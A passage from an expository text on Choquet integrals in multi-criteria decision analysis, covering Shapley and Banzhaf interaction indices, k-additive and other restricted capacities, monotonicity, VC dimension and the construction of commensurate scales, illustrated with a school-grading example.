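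*An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players* (Roubens and Grabisch, 1999) derives the general form of such an index from three axioms. Linearity means that the index of a mixture of two capacities is the same mixture of their indices. Symmetry means that the criteria's labels do not matter. The dummy axiom means that a criterion that adds the same amount to every group has that amount as its importance and interacts with no others. Any index that satisfies all three is a weighted sum of second differences, or their equivalents for larger groups, with weights that depend only on the sizes of the groups.

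Two more axioms fix those weights. The recursive axiom takes one member j out of a group and compares the index of the remaining members when j is present with their index when j is absent. The index of the whole group is the first minus the second. For mathematics and physics, this is 0.075 − 0.525. The efficiency axiom requires the values of the individual criteria to add up to the weight of the full set.

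Fujimoto and colleagues consider the recursive axiom technical and tailor-made, since it almost assumes the result. They replace it with an axiom about partnerships. A partnership is a group of criteria that add nothing until all of them are present, like the two signatures required on a cheque. The axiom requires the interaction among the partners to equal the importance of a single criterion that replaces them. This axiom is easier to judge on its merits, and together with efficiency and a few general axioms it leads to the same index.

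### The Banzhaf alternative

Giving every group T the same weight, instead of every size of T, produces the Banzhaf value and the Banzhaf interaction index. For the school, the Banzhaf values are 0.3 for each science and 0.425 for literature. They add up to 1.025, so they violate efficiency. However, the Banzhaf values of two criteria add up to the value of the single criterion that results from merging them. Merging the sciences gives a criterion with a Banzhaf value of 0.6, which is 0.3 + 0.3. The Shapley values of the two sciences add up to 0.583, but the merged criterion has a Shapley value of 0.6.

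The Banzhaf value suits multilinear utility as the Shapley value suits the Choquet integral. In the multilinear formula, the coefficient of the physics score is 0.45 − 0.4M + 0.15L − 0.1ML, where M and L are the other two scores. If M and L are independent and uniformly distributed, the coefficient averages 0.45 − 0.2 + 0.075 − 0.025 = 0.3, which is the Banzhaf value of physics.

With three criteria, the Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices of a pair are equal, because there is one group T of each size. With more criteria, they can even differ in sign. Suppose there are four criteria, and any one weighs 0.1, any two 0.6, any three 0.8 and all four 1. The second difference for any pair is 0.4 when neither of the other criteria is satisfied, −0.3 when one is and 0 when both are. The Shapley index averages these three values and gives 0.033, a slight synergy. The Banzhaf index averages over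 all four groups T, two of which contain one criterion, so it includes −0.3 twice and gives −0.05, a slight redundancy.

The disagreement grows with the number of criteria. With ten, the Shapley version gives 1/9 of the total weight to the case in which no other criterion is satisfied, while the Banzhaf version gives that case 1/256 and puts most of its weight on options that satisfy about half of the other criteria. An analyst who reports a small interaction index should therefore say which of the two averages was used.

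### Vetoes, favors and tolerance

A criterion is a veto if the overall score never exceeds the score on that criterion, and a favor if the overall score never falls below it. For the Choquet integral, a criterion is a veto exactly when every group without it has weight 0, and a favor exactly when its own weight is 1. No capacity can combine a veto on one criterion with a favor on another, because the first score would always have to be at least as high as the second.

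Such extremes are rare, so Marichal defines degrees between 0 and 1. The degree of favor is the average weight of the incomplete groups that contain the criterion. The degree of veto is 1 minus the average weight of the non-empty groups that leave it out. Both averages count each group size equally. For literature, the favor degree is (0.3 + 0.9)/2 = 0.6 and the veto degree is 1 − (0.45 + 0.5)/2 = 0.525. Each science has a favor degree of 0.575 and a veto degree of 0.3625. Literature differs from a science mainly in its veto degree, so a poor literature mark holds a student back much more than a poor mark in one science.

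The orness of a Choquet integral measures how tolerant it is overall. It is 0 for the minimum, which requires every criterion to be satisfied, 1 for the maximum, which requires only one, and 0.5 for any weighted mean. It is calculated from where the integral's average lies between the averages of the minimum and the maximum when scores on the criteria are independent and uniform. With three criteria, those two averages are 0.25 and 0.75. The school's average is 0.542, so its orness is 0.583, and Marichal concludes that the school slightly favours its students. Although the school wants students without weak points, it accepts either science in place of the other, and this tolerance outweighs its demand that students also do well in literature.

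### Opposite interactions that cancel

Because an interaction index is an average, synergy in some cases can cancel redundancy in others. Suppose criteria 1 and 2 weigh 0.3 each and criterion 3 weighs 0.2. Criteria 1 and 2 together weigh 0.8, the other two pairs weigh 0.7 each, and all three criteria weigh 1. For criteria 1 and 2, the second differences are

- without criterion 3: 0.8 − 0.3 − 0.3 + 0 = 0.2
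- with criterion 3: 1 − 0.7 − 0.7 + 0.2 = −0.2

The two criteria are synergistic for an option that fails criterion 3 and redundant for one that satisfies it, but their interaction index is 0. The same is true of the other two pairs. An analyst who looked only at the Shapley values (0.367, 0.367 and 0.267) and the pairwise indices could not distinguish this Choquet integral from a weighted mean with those weights.

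Yet the capacity leads to a preference reversal that no additive model can represent. An even option scores 0.5 on both criteria 1 and 2, while an uneven one scores 1 on criterion 1 and 0 on criterion 2. If both options score 0 on criterion 3, the Choquet integral is 0.4 for the even one and 0.3 for the uneven one. If both score 1 on criterion 3, it is 0.6 for the even one and 0.7 for the uneven one.

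The two-out-of-three examiner is a more familiar case. Any two tests have a second difference of 1 when the candidate has failed the third and −1 when the candidate has passed it. These average to 0, so every pair index is 0. The Shapley values are all 1/3. A simple average has the same pair indices and Shapley values, but the examiner's Choquet integral is the median.

The problem is visible in the index of the triple, which is −0.4 in the first example and −2 in the second. With many criteria, however, few analysts will calculate and interpret an index for every large group.

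Machine-learning researchers use these indices to explain a model's predictions. They treat the input features as players and define the value of a group as the prediction when all the other features are masked or averaged out. Unlike a capacity, this value can fall when a feature joins the group. *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (2024) traces Shapley interaction values in this field to Grabisch and Roubens's 1999 axioms and to work by Lundberg and colleagues in 2018. An exact calculation needs the prediction for all 2ⁿ groups of n features, so most methods estimate the indices from a sample of groups. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) fits decision trees to the sampled groups and calculates the trees' indices exactly, which works with thousands of features. The full calculation is feasible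 with twelve features, and *Cut Rank of Coalitional Value Tensors Counts Cross-Cut Harsanyi Interactions* (Katar, 2026) reports it for 24 twelve-word sentences in six language models. Interactions among three or more words accounted for 14% to 27% of the variance, so indices for single words and pairs would have missed a substantial part.

Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* that a single signed number per pair is the wrong way to summarize interaction. Their test case is a model that predicts whether the sum of three random bits is odd. The average prediction is 0.5 until all three bits are known, when it becomes 0 or 1, so all the interaction belongs to the triple. Some indices miss this interaction because they give every pair a value of 0. The Shapley interaction index assigns half of the triple's coefficient to each pair,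 which gives values of 0.25 or −0.25, although any two bits reveal nothing about whether the sum is odd without the third.

Aghilar and colleagues acknowledge that this is an exact failure in one small model, not a general impossibility theorem. The failure also occurs in reports that stop at pairs, since an index for the triple would reveal the interaction. The cancellation example is stronger evidence for their view because a single pair in it has both synergy and redundancy, and one signed number cannot show both.

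Their remedy is to report extremes instead of an average. For a pair, they take the largest synergy and the largest redundancy over all groups of other features. In the cancellation example, both are 0.2. For a single feature, uniqueness is the smallest gain it brings to any group, redundancy is its gain on its own minus that minimum, and synergy is its largest gain minus its gain on its own. Applied to the school's capacity, this gives:

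| Subject | Uniqueness | Redundancy | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.15 |
| Physics | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.15 |
| Literature | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 |

These numbers show more clearly than the Shapley values that, under the school's policy, another subject can replace most of what a science contributes but nothing can replace literature. Their weakness is that each extreme depends on a single group, which may resemble hardly any real option.

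### When preferences do not determine the sign

An index describes a capacity, but an analyst who fits a capacity to a decision maker's choices usually wants to describe the decision maker. Many capacities may fit the same choices, and their indices may differ. Mayag and Bouyssou (2019), in *Necessary and possible interaction between criteria in a 2-additive Choquet integral model*, show how much this matters using the example of the dean whose choice between statistics and language depends on the mathematics mark.

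The dean prefers 11 in statistics and 9 in language to 13 and 7 if the mathematics mark is 16, and the reverse if it is 6. Writing out the four Choquet integrals reduces these judgements to two inequalities:

μ(mathematics, statistics) < [1 + μ(mathematics)] / 2,
μ(statistics, language) < 2μ(statistics).

Neither compares the weight of mathematics and statistics together with the sum of their separate weights, so the choices leave open whether the two are redundant. Mayag and Bouyssou list nine capacities that fit. Three of them have these interaction indices:

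| Pair | First capacity | Second capacity | Third capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, statistics | 0 | −0.63 | 0.10 |
| Mathematics, language | 0.75 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Statistics, language | 0 | −0.10 | 0.10 |

The dean's two choices do not establish the usual explanation of the reversal, that statistics partly duplicates mathematics. The second capacity is consistent with that explanation, but the third produces the same choices with synergy between every pair of subjects. Among capacities with no coefficients for triples, the choices show only that the three interaction indices cannot all be 0. The explanation may still be true, but support for it has to come from what the dean says about the subjects.

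Mayag and Bouyssou call an interaction necessary if its index has the same sign in every capacity that fits the preferences, and possible if it has that sign in at least one. They recommend interpreting only necessary interactions. Redundancy is hard to establish from binary alternatives. If a decision maker gives only strict preferences among options that are satisfactory on at most two criteria, and some capacity without interactions among three or more criteria fits, then another such capacity fits in which every pair is synergistic. They construct it by arranging the options in levels, with each option above those it is preferred to, and multiplying the weights by 2n from one level to the next. A pair is always at least one level above each of its members, so it weighs more than both of them together. Kaldjob Kaldjob, Mayag and Bouyssou (2022), in *On the interpretation of the interaction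 index between criteria*, report the same result for general capacities and for groups of any size.

An absence of interaction is never necessary either if all the preferences are strict, because a small enough change in the capacity can move an interaction index away from 0 without changing any of those preferences.

Preferences involving options with intermediate scores can determine the sign of the interaction index. With two criteria, a decision maker who prefers both (1, 0) and (0, 1) to (0.5, 0.5) must give each criterion a weight above 0.5, so the index is negative in every capacity consistent with these preferences. A decision maker who prefers (0.4, 0.4) to both (1, 0) and (0, 1) must give each criterion a weight below 0.4, so the index is above 0.2. These conclusions depend on how the analyst scores the options. If the 0.4 were rescored as 0.6, the second decision maker's weights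 could be anything below 0.6, and the sign would be undetermined.

For larger problems, Mayag and Bouyssou use linear programming to check whether any capacity that fits the comparisons gives a pair's interaction index the opposite sign. If one does, the analyst needs more comparisons. Judgements about how much better one option is than another would narrow the range further, but Mayag and Bouyssou doubt that analysts can obtain them reliably.

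## How the number of parameters grows, and the restricted models that limit it

The more weights a capacity has, the more comparisons an analyst needs to determine them. Three criteria require six weights, which a school can discuss one by one. Ten criteria require more than a thousand, and twenty require more than a million. Analysts therefore usually restrict the capacity before they estimate it, most often by allowing interactions only between pairs of criteria. Every restriction rules out some preferences, including a few that are simple and natural.

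### Counting weights and constraints

With n criteria there are 2ⁿ groups. The boundary conditions fix the weights of two of them, which leaves 2ⁿ − 2 free. A weighted mean has n weights that add up to 1, so n − 1 are free. If only single criteria and pairs can have non-zero Möbius coefficients, there are n(n + 1)/2 coefficients. These also add up to 1, so n(n + 1)/2 − 1 are free.

| | n = 3 | n = 5 | n = 10 | n = 20 |
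|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free parameters: weighted mean, n − 1 | 2 | 4 | 9 | 19 |
| Free parameters: single criteria and pairs, n(n + 1)/2 − 1 | 5 | 14 | 54 | 209 |
| Free parameters: groups of up to three | 6 | 24 | 174 | 1,349 |
| Free parameters: general capacity, 2ⁿ − 2 | 6 | 30 | 1,022 | 1,048,574 |
| Possible interaction terms, 2ⁿ − n − 1 | 4 | 26 | 1,013 | 1,048,555 |
| Monotonicity constraints, n × 2ⁿ⁻¹ | 12 | 80 | 5,120 | 10,485,760 |

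At one question a minute, asking for every group weight would take 17 hours with ten criteria and two years without a break with twenty. Published parameter counts sometimes differ by one from those given here. *RIGA* (2023), for example, gives (n² + n)/2 values for the model with pairs, because it includes the coefficient that the others determine.

The interaction terms are the Möbius coefficients of all groups with at least two members. Each monotonicity constraint requires that adding a given criterion to a given group does not lower the weight. Each of the n criteria can join any of the 2ⁿ⁻¹ groups formed from the others, so there are n2ⁿ⁻¹ constraints. They limit the values the weights can take but do not reduce the number of free weights. The school's capacity satisfies all twelve of its constraints with strict inequality, so each of its six weights could change slightly while the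 others stay fixed.

### Limiting the size of interacting groups

Grabisch introduced the most common restriction, k-additivity, in 1997. A capacity is k-additive if its Möbius coefficients are 0 for every group of more than k criteria and at least one group of exactly k criteria has a non-zero coefficient. An additive capacity is 1-additive. With n criteria, the k-additive model has C(n, 1) + C(n, 2) + … + C(n, k) − 1 free parameters, where C(n, i) is the number of groups of i criteria.

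In a k-additive capacity, the weights of groups with up to k members determine all the other weights. With three criteria and k = 2, the weight of the full set must equal the sum of the three pair weights minus the sum of the three single weights. For the school, this is 0.5 + 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.45 − 0.45 − 0.3 = 1.1, but the full set has weight 1. The Möbius coefficient for all three subjects is therefore −0.1 rather than 0, so the capacity is not 2-additive.

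2-additivity means that two criteria interact in the same way whatever else the option satisfies, so the interaction index of a pair equals its Möbius coefficient. The school would have to consider the sciences equally redundant for students who are good and bad at literature. This would be a small change, with one number replacing −0.4 and −0.5. The two-out-of-three examiner's rule cannot be made 2-additive, because the interaction between any two tests switches from 1 to −1 when the candidate passes the third.

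Grabisch and Labreuche write that 2-additivity is probably the best compromise between low complexity and richness. They also cite experiments from 2002 in which 2-additive capacities approximated evaluations almost as well as general ones. *Elicitation of the parameters of a multi-criteria sorting model* (2026) reports that analysts generally use k = 2 or k = 3. In the sorting model, a capacity and a threshold describe which groups of criteria are sufficient to accept an option.

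Pairs can matter even for such yes-or-no decisions. Suppose an employer accepts candidates who satisfy criteria 1 and 2, or criteria 3 and 4, but rejects those who satisfy only 1 and 3 or only 2 and 4. With additive weights, the accepted pairs have the same total weight as the rejected pairs, because both totals count each criterion once, so the accepted pairs cannot both reach the threshold while the rejected pairs both fall short. A 2-additive capacity with a Möbius coefficient of 0.5 for each accepted pair gives the right decisions at a threshold of 0.5.

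### The pairwise Choquet integral

With a 2-additive capacity, the minimum form of the Choquet integral contains only single scores and the lower score of each pair. The lower of two scores a and b is (a + b)/2 − |a − b|/2. Substituting this for every minimum gives each criterion half the index of every pair it belongs to, on top of its own coefficient. The result is its Shapley value, so

U = Σ φ(i)uᵢ − ½ Σ I(ij)|uᵢ − uⱼ|, with the second sum over all pairs.

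The overall score is therefore a weighted mean with an adjustment for uneven scores. A difference between the scores on two criteria lowers the overall score if the criteria are synergistic and raises it if they are redundant.

The other useful form has no negative weights. The lower and higher of two scores add up to a + b, so a negative weight on the lower score can become a positive weight on the higher one if the single weights change to compensate. This gives

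U = Σ aᵢuᵢ + Σ I(ij) min(uᵢ, uⱼ) + Σ |I(ij)| max(uᵢ, uⱼ),

where the minima cover the synergistic pairs, the maxima cover the redundant pairs, and aᵢ = φ(i) − ½ Σⱼ |I(ij)|. The weights are all at least 0 and add up to 1, so Grabisch and Labreuche interpret each as a percentage contribution to the score.

A 2-additive capacity close to the school's has coefficients of 0.4 for each science, 0.3 for literature, −0.4 for the two sciences together and 0.15 for literature with either science. The Shapley values are 0.275 for each science and 0.45 for literature. For student A, with 18 in mathematics, 16 in physics and 10 in literature, the three forms agree:

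| Form | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Minima | 0.4 × 18 + 0.4 × 16 + 0.3 × 10 − 0.4 × 16 + 0.15 × 10 + 0.15 × 10 | 13.2 |
| Differences | 0.275 × 18 + 0.275 × 16 + 0.45 × 10 − ½(−0.4 × 2 + 0.15 × 8 + 0.15 × 6) | 13.2 |
| Non-negative weights | 0.3 × 10 + 0.4 × 18 + 0.15 × 10 + 0.15 × 10 | 13.2 |

In the form with non-negative weights, literature contributes 30% of the score, the higher of the two science marks 40%, the lower of literature and mathematics 15%, and the lower of literature and physics 15%. Neither science has a weight of its own, because under this capacity neither adds anything to the other.

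This capacity still reproduces the reversal that no additive model can fit. When both students have 18 in mathematics, the one with 12 in physics and 16 in literature scores 16.2 and the one with 14 in each scores 15.6. When both have 8 in mathematics, the scores are 12.6 and 13.1. But student B now gets 13.5 and overtakes A, who was 0.3 marks ahead under the school's capacity. Another 2-additive capacity keeps the original order, with 13.6 for A and 13.55 for B. Its coefficients are 0.45 for each science, 0.3 for literature, −0.45 for the pair of sciences and 0.125 for each of the other pairs. Whether dropping the triple changes the ranking of these students therefore depends on how the analyst adjusts the other coefficients.

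*CHOQOLATE* (Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel, 2026) uses the non-negative weights in an image classifier. Another model first scores how well an image matches concepts such as hair, muzzle and tail, and pairwise Choquet integrals then combine these scores. One of the paper's datasets describes birds with 226 concepts. A general capacity on 226 criteria would have about 10^68 free parameters, while a pairwise one has 25,650.

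Their formula gives each concept a weight, and each pair one weight on its minimum and another on its maximum. As Kazmierczak and colleagues point out, it covers every pairwise Choquet integral, but it has n² weights for only n(n + 1)/2 − 1 free parameters. Raising both weights of a pair by 0.1 and lowering the weight of each of its members by 0.1 leaves every score unchanged. A positive weight on a maximum therefore does not establish that two concepts are redundant, because the sign of their interaction depends on the difference between the pair's two weights.

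### How strong pairwise interactions can be

Monotonicity limits the interactions of each criterion. When criterion i joins a group T in a 2-additive capacity, the weight rises by its coefficient plus I(ij) for every j already in T. In terms of the Shapley value, the rise is

φ(i) + ½(sum of I(ij) for j in T) − ½(sum of I(ij) for j outside T).

It is smallest when T contains every criterion that is redundant with i and none that is synergistic with it. All the interaction terms then count against i, which leaves φ(i) − ½ Σⱼ |I(ij)|. The capacity is therefore monotone exactly when

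½ Σⱼ |I(ij)| ≤ φ(i) for every criterion i.

These n conditions replace the n × 2ⁿ⁻¹ constraints in the table. In the example, both sides of the condition equal 0.275 for each science, so the school could not make the sciences more redundant without changing something else.

Adding the n conditions limits the total interaction. Each pair appears twice on the left, each time as half the absolute value of its index, and the Shapley values on the right add up to 1. The absolute values of all the pair indices therefore add up to at most 1, and their average is at most 2/(n(n − 1)), which is 0.33 for three criteria, 0.022 for ten and 0.0053 for twenty.

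A model with many criteria can still have a few strong interactions. If ten criteria each have a Shapley value of 0.1, one pair can have an interaction index as high as 0.2, but then neither criterion in that pair can interact with any other. An analyst who finds an index of 0.02 in a pairwise model with ten criteria should compare it with this limit of 0.2 before calling it small.

General capacities do not have this limit. If the overall score is the lowest of ten scores, each of the 45 pairs has an index of 1/9, and the indices add up to 5. In a pairwise model, the total can be at most a fifth of that. A pairwise model fitted to a decision maker who insists on all ten criteria would therefore greatly understate the interactions.

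### Monotonicity with larger groups

With coefficients only up to pairs, monotonicity needs just one condition per criterion, because each other criterion in the group changes the rise in capacity by a fixed amount. Once triples have coefficients, that amount depends on which other criteria are present. The rise is then a quadratic function of variables that are 1 for criteria in the group and 0 for the rest, and minimising such functions is NP-hard in general. Moving from k = 2 to k = 3 therefore makes the monotonicity constraints much harder to handle, even though the number of parameters for ten criteria grows only from 54 to 174.

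In their 2016 work on generalized additive models, Grabisch and Labreuche prove that every 2-additive capacity is a weighted average of pass-or-fail rules that involve at most two criteria each. The n² possible rules require that criterion i is satisfied, that both i and j are, or that at least one of them is. Their shares in the average are the non-negative weights on scores, minima and maxima. For larger k, Combarro and Miranda Menéndez (2009) report that some k-additive capacities that are not mixtures of other k-additive capacities give some sets of criteria weights other than 0 and 1. Describing these capacities as mixtures of pass-or-fail rules requires rules with interactions among more than k criteria.

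The result for pairs also helps with generalized additive utility, where attributes have several levels and need no common scale. Suppose the utility of ten attributes with five levels each is a sum of functions of one or two attributes. It then has 1,175 unknowns, one for each level of each attribute and each pair of levels of two attributes. Requiring that the total never fall when one attribute improves by one level gives 78,125,000 constraints. Grabisch and Labreuche's decomposition uses non-negative terms that never fall when an attribute improves, so each term can be constrained separately, and 1,840 constraints suffice.

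*Polyhedral Methods for Cooperative Games* (2026), whose authors include Tiwary and Grabisch, covers stronger conditions on k-additive functions. In an l-monotone function, the interaction among any two to l criteria is never negative, whichever other criteria are present. Supermodularity is the case l = 2.

For any fixed k, a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently, can test whether a k-additive function is (k − 1)-monotone. The program's size is proportional to the number of coefficients. Testing for l-monotonicity is intractable, however, when l is from 2 to k − 2. An exact description of the k-additive, l-monotone functions on n criteria needs at least 1.5ⁿ⁻ˡ linear inequalities, even with auxiliary variables. For supermodularity (l = 2) and forty criteria, this minimum is about 4.9 million.

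A stricter condition can be easier to test. If groups of up to four criteria have coefficients, 3-monotonicity is easy to check, but supermodularity, which is less strict, is hard. The theorem does not cover ordinary monotonicity, which every capacity must satisfy and which is weaker than all of these conditions. The team suggests applying the method to capacities next.

### Simple rules that need the full set

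Limiting the size of groups can exclude preferences that are easy to state. Suppose a decision maker uses a weighted mean and adds a bonus for options that do well on every criterion. The score is

U = w₁u₁ + … + wₙuₙ + b × (lowest of all n scores),

where the weights and b add up to 1. The bonus b is the Möbius coefficient of the full set. A capacity has only one set of Möbius coefficients, so no k-additive capacity with k below n gives the same scores. In the example with single weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and a bonus of 0.4, a 2-additive capacity with the same weights for singles and pairs would have to give the full set 0.6 instead of 1.

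Herin and colleagues conclude that a preference for balanced options is incompatible with k-additivity for any k below n, but this holds only for this particular bonus, not for balance in general. A pairwise model can favour balance. For example, with three criteria and a coefficient of 1/3 for each pair, an option that scores 0.5 on every criterion gets 0.5, while one that scores 1 on a single criterion and 0 on the others gets 0. However, a pairwise model cannot restrict the whole reward to options that satisfy every criterion.

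An analyst can also miss such a bonus by asking the decision maker only to rank binary alternatives. In the example, additive weights of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 put all eight binary alternatives in the same order as the capacity with the bonus. To find the bonus, the analyst needs the decision maker's judgements about intermediate options or about the size of improvements.

The Hurwicz rule takes a weighted average of an option's lowest and highest scores. If α is the weight of the lowest score,

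U = α × (lowest score) + (1 − α) × (highest score).

The rule has only one parameter, but its Möbius coefficients involve groups of every size. In the minimum form, the highest score equals the sum of all single scores, minus the lowest score of every pair, plus the lowest score of every triple, and so on with alternating signs. The full set therefore has a coefficient of 1 when n is odd and 2α − 1 when n is even. If n is even and α is 0.5, this coefficient is 0 and the rule is (n − 1)-additive; with two criteria, it is then the simple average. Otherwise, the rule is not k-additive for any k below n.

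### Other restrictions and what they give up

Other restricted families allow interactions within large groups of criteria but limit the capacity in another way. λ-measures need only one weight per criterion, but they give every interaction the same sign. The table lists the number of parameters in less rigid families for ten criteria.

| Restriction | Example with ten criteria | Free parameters |
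|---|---|---|
| p-symmetric | Two classes of five interchangeable criteria | 34 |
| k-tolerant or k-intolerant | k = 3 | 55 |
| k-interactive | k = 2, with the weight of all triples set in advance | 55 |
| Hierarchical | Two branches of five, with general capacities throughout | 62 |
| Sparse | All single criteria and five known interactions | 14 |

A p-symmetric capacity divides the criteria into p classes, and within each class only the number of satisfied criteria matters. If the classes have n₁, …, nₚ members, the capacity has (n₁ + 1) × … × (nₚ + 1) − 2 free parameters. With a single class, the Choquet integral is an ordered weighted average, of which the Hurwicz rule is an example.

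The school's capacity is 2-symmetric because mathematics and physics are interchangeable in every group of subjects. Four numbers describe it fully: 0.45 for one science, 0.5 for both, 0.3 for literature and 0.9 for literature with one science. This model has one parameter fewer than the pairwise model and still includes the interaction of all three subjects. However, it does not allow the school to value mathematics even slightly more than physics.

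**Tolerance.** Marichal's k-intolerant capacities keep the overall score from exceeding the kth-lowest score by giving a weight of 0 to every group of n − k or fewer criteria. A k-tolerant capacity keeps the overall score from falling below the kth-highest score by giving a weight of 1 to every group of at least k criteria. These families suit decision makers with a fixed attitude to failure or success, and the two-out-of-three examiner is both 2-intolerant and 2-tolerant. But a 3-intolerant capacity on ten criteria gives an overall score of 0 to an option with perfect scores on seven criteria and 0 on the other three, the same as to an option that scores 0 on all ten.

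**Interchangeable large groups.** Gleb Beliakov and Jian-Zhang Wu proposed k-interactive capacities in 2019. Groups of up to k criteria can have any weights that satisfy monotonicity. All groups of k + 1 criteria have the same weight, and the weight then rises to 1 in equal steps as criteria are added. The analyst needs judgements only about small groups, but once an option satisfies more than k criteria, it no longer matters which ones they are. With k = 2, for example, a school could not heavily penalise an option for lacking one essential criterion if it satisfied many others.

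**Hierarchies.** A hierarchical model combines the criteria in each branch into one score and then combines the branch scores. With twenty criteria in four branches of five, it needs 4 × 30 + 14 = 134 parameters if the capacities are general, or 4 × 14 + 9 = 65 if they are pairwise. In 2020, Bresson and colleagues designed a network with a fixed hierarchy of pairwise Choquet integrals. Kazmierczak and colleagues instead let the training data determine which concepts contribute to each of eight intermediate scores.

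The tree has to match the decision maker's preferences. If the school puts mathematics and physics in one branch, takes the better mark as the science score, and combines it with literature using weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the model reproduces the reversal. If physics and literature form a branch and mathematics stands alone, no choice of capacities can reproduce it, because the branch score would rank combinations of physics and literature marks the same way at every level of mathematics.

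Some hierarchies also extend the model, because they represent preferences that no single Choquet integral can. One example scores a student by the lower of the literature mark and the average of the mathematics and physics marks. Which of these two is lower can change while the order of the three marks stays the same, but a Choquet integral has only one linear formula for each order.

A sparse capacity has few non-zero Möbius coefficients, but these may belong to groups of any size. The weighted mean with an all-criteria bonus has only n + 1 non-zero coefficients, so it is sparse even with twenty criteria. The analyst does not have to limit group size in advance, but has to find the relevant groups among the 2ⁿ − n − 1 that contain at least two criteria. Herin and colleagues use learning algorithms to find them.

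Sparsity also depends on how the analyst writes the model. When α is below 1, the Hurwicz rule for ten criteria has at least 1,022 non-zero Möbius coefficients, but it needs only two terms if the analyst uses both minima and maxima.

### The flexibility of Choquet classifiers

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures a model's flexibility more directly than a count of parameters, which does not show how much monotonicity restricts the model in practice. A model that accepts an option when its score exceeds a threshold shatters a set of options if, for every way of dividing the set into accepted and rejected options, some choice of parameters produces that division. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set the model can shatter. A model with a high VC dimension can fit many arbitrary patterns of past decisions, so a close fit is little evidence of how well it will predict new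 ones.

Hüllermeier and Fallah Tehrani, in *On the VC-Dimension of the Choquet Integral*, prove that the VC dimension for n criteria is at least C(n, n/2), with n/2 rounded down. They consider all binary alternatives that satisfy exactly half the criteria, with the same rounding. None of these dominates another, so monotonicity never requires accepting one because another is accepted. Any p of them can be accepted by giving a Möbius coefficient of 1/p to the set of criteria that each one satisfies, and 0 to all other sets. Each chosen alternative then scores 1/p and the rest score 0, so a threshold of 1/(2p) separates them. If every alternative is to be rejected, the full set of criteria gets a coefficient of 1 instead.

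The upper bound is 2ⁿ. In its minimum form, the Choquet integral is a linear function of 2ⁿ − 1 minima, and the VC dimension of a linear classifier is at most one more than the number of its inputs. The same two arguments give bounds for the restricted models:

| Model | n = 10 | n = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean | 10 to 11 | 20 to 21 |
| Pairwise Choquet integral | 45 to 56 | 190 to 211 |
| General Choquet integral | 252 to 1,024 | 184,756 to 1,048,576 |

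The lower bound for the general model grows roughly as 2ⁿ/√n, so the model's flexibility is nearly exponential even with the monotonicity constraints. Excluding redundancy would not reduce this bound, because the capacities used in the proof have no negative coefficients. These capacities also have no coefficients for groups of more than half the criteria, so k-additivity lowers the bound only when k is below about n/2, in which case the bound is C(n, k).

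Hüllermeier and Fallah Tehrani conclude that learning a general Choquet integral risks overfitting, or reproducing the training examples while predicting new ones poorly. They recommend k-additivity to control this, but add that the VC dimension describes a worst case. Some methods with a very high or infinite VC dimension predict well, especially when the learning procedure penalises complicated solutions.

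## Common scales, neutral points and the axioms behind the Choquet integral

A Choquet model needs both a capacity and scores that can be compared across criteria, because the integral sorts an option's scores before weighting them. The scales must therefore be commensurate, meaning that equal scores on two criteria stand for equal satisfaction. Additive models and generalized additive utility functions don't need commensurate scales. Much of the theory of the Choquet integral is about where such scales could come from.

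### What happens when one scale shifts

Suppose a student has 14 in mathematics, 13 in physics and 15 in literature, and the school uses its usual capacity. A stricter literature teacher then takes over and gives every student 3 marks less for the same work.

| Literature mark | Order of marks | Weight of mathematics | Weight of physics | Weight of literature | Choquet integral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
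| 15 | Literature, mathematics, physics | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 14.2 |
| 12 | Mathematics, physics, literature | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 12.95 |

The student's work is the same, but literature has moved from best subject to worst, and its weight has risen from 0.3 to 0.5.

With a weighted mean in the ratio 3 : 3 : 2, every student's total would fall by 0.75 and the ranking would stay the same. With the Choquet integral, student A (18, 16 and 10 under the old teacher) drops from 13.9 to 12.4, while student B (10, 12 and 18) drops only from 13.6 to 12.7 and overtakes A. A change of unit causes a similar problem. If an analyst doubles all the literature scores in a weighted mean, halving the weight of literature restores the ranking. In a Choquet integral, the doubling also changes which subjects count as a student's best and worst, and adjusting a single weight cannot undo that.

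The problem is easier to see with cars than with school marks, which all run from 0 to 20. Grabisch and Labreuche ask whether a buyer prefers a fuel consumption of 5 litres per 100 km to a top speed of 200 km/h, and point out that the question generally makes no sense to the buyer. Timonin notes that the additive model makes the units of different attributes comparable but not their absolute levels. Choice under uncertainty, where Schmeidler first used the integral, avoids the problem because the outcomes in every state of the world come from one set, such as amounts of money.

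### Building a common scale from two reference levels

Labreuche and Grabisch (2008), in *The Choquet integral for the aggregation of interval scales*, avoid the buyer's unanswerable question by asking for only two comparisons across attributes. For each attribute, the decision maker names a completely unacceptable level, scored 0, and a perfectly satisfactory level, scored 1. Judgements within each attribute then determine the remaining scores.

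Suppose the buyer finds fuel consumption of 12 litres per 100 km unacceptable and 4 litres perfect, and a top speed of 120 km/h unacceptable and 200 km/h perfect. If going from 12 to 8 litres is as big an improvement as going from 8 to 4, then 8 litres scores 0.5. If going from 120 to 150 km/h is as big an improvement as going from 150 to 200, then 150 km/h also scores 0.5. In the model, 8 litres and 150 km/h are then equally satisfactory, although nobody asked the buyer to compare them. This result depends heavily on the reference levels. If the buyer's real limit were 16 litres and the scale a straight line, 8 litres would score 0.67, and speed would count in the integral as the weaker point of a car that uses 8 litres and reaches 150 km/h.

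The judgements within an attribute come from MACBETH, a questioning method developed by Carlos Bana e Costa and Jean-Claude Vansnick. For each pair of levels, the decision maker says which is more attractive and places the difference in one of six categories, from very weak to extreme. Asking about every pair produces more answers than the scale needs, which exposes mistakes. For example, if the differences between a and b and between b and c are both very weak, the difference between a and c cannot be extreme. Several value functions usually fit the answers, and the method picks one.

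Under a Choquet integral, the analyst can't simply ask about one attribute in isolation, because criteria interact. The questions therefore concern complete options in which one attribute varies and all the others are at their unacceptable levels. The overall score of such an option is

U = μ(i) × uᵢ(xᵢ),

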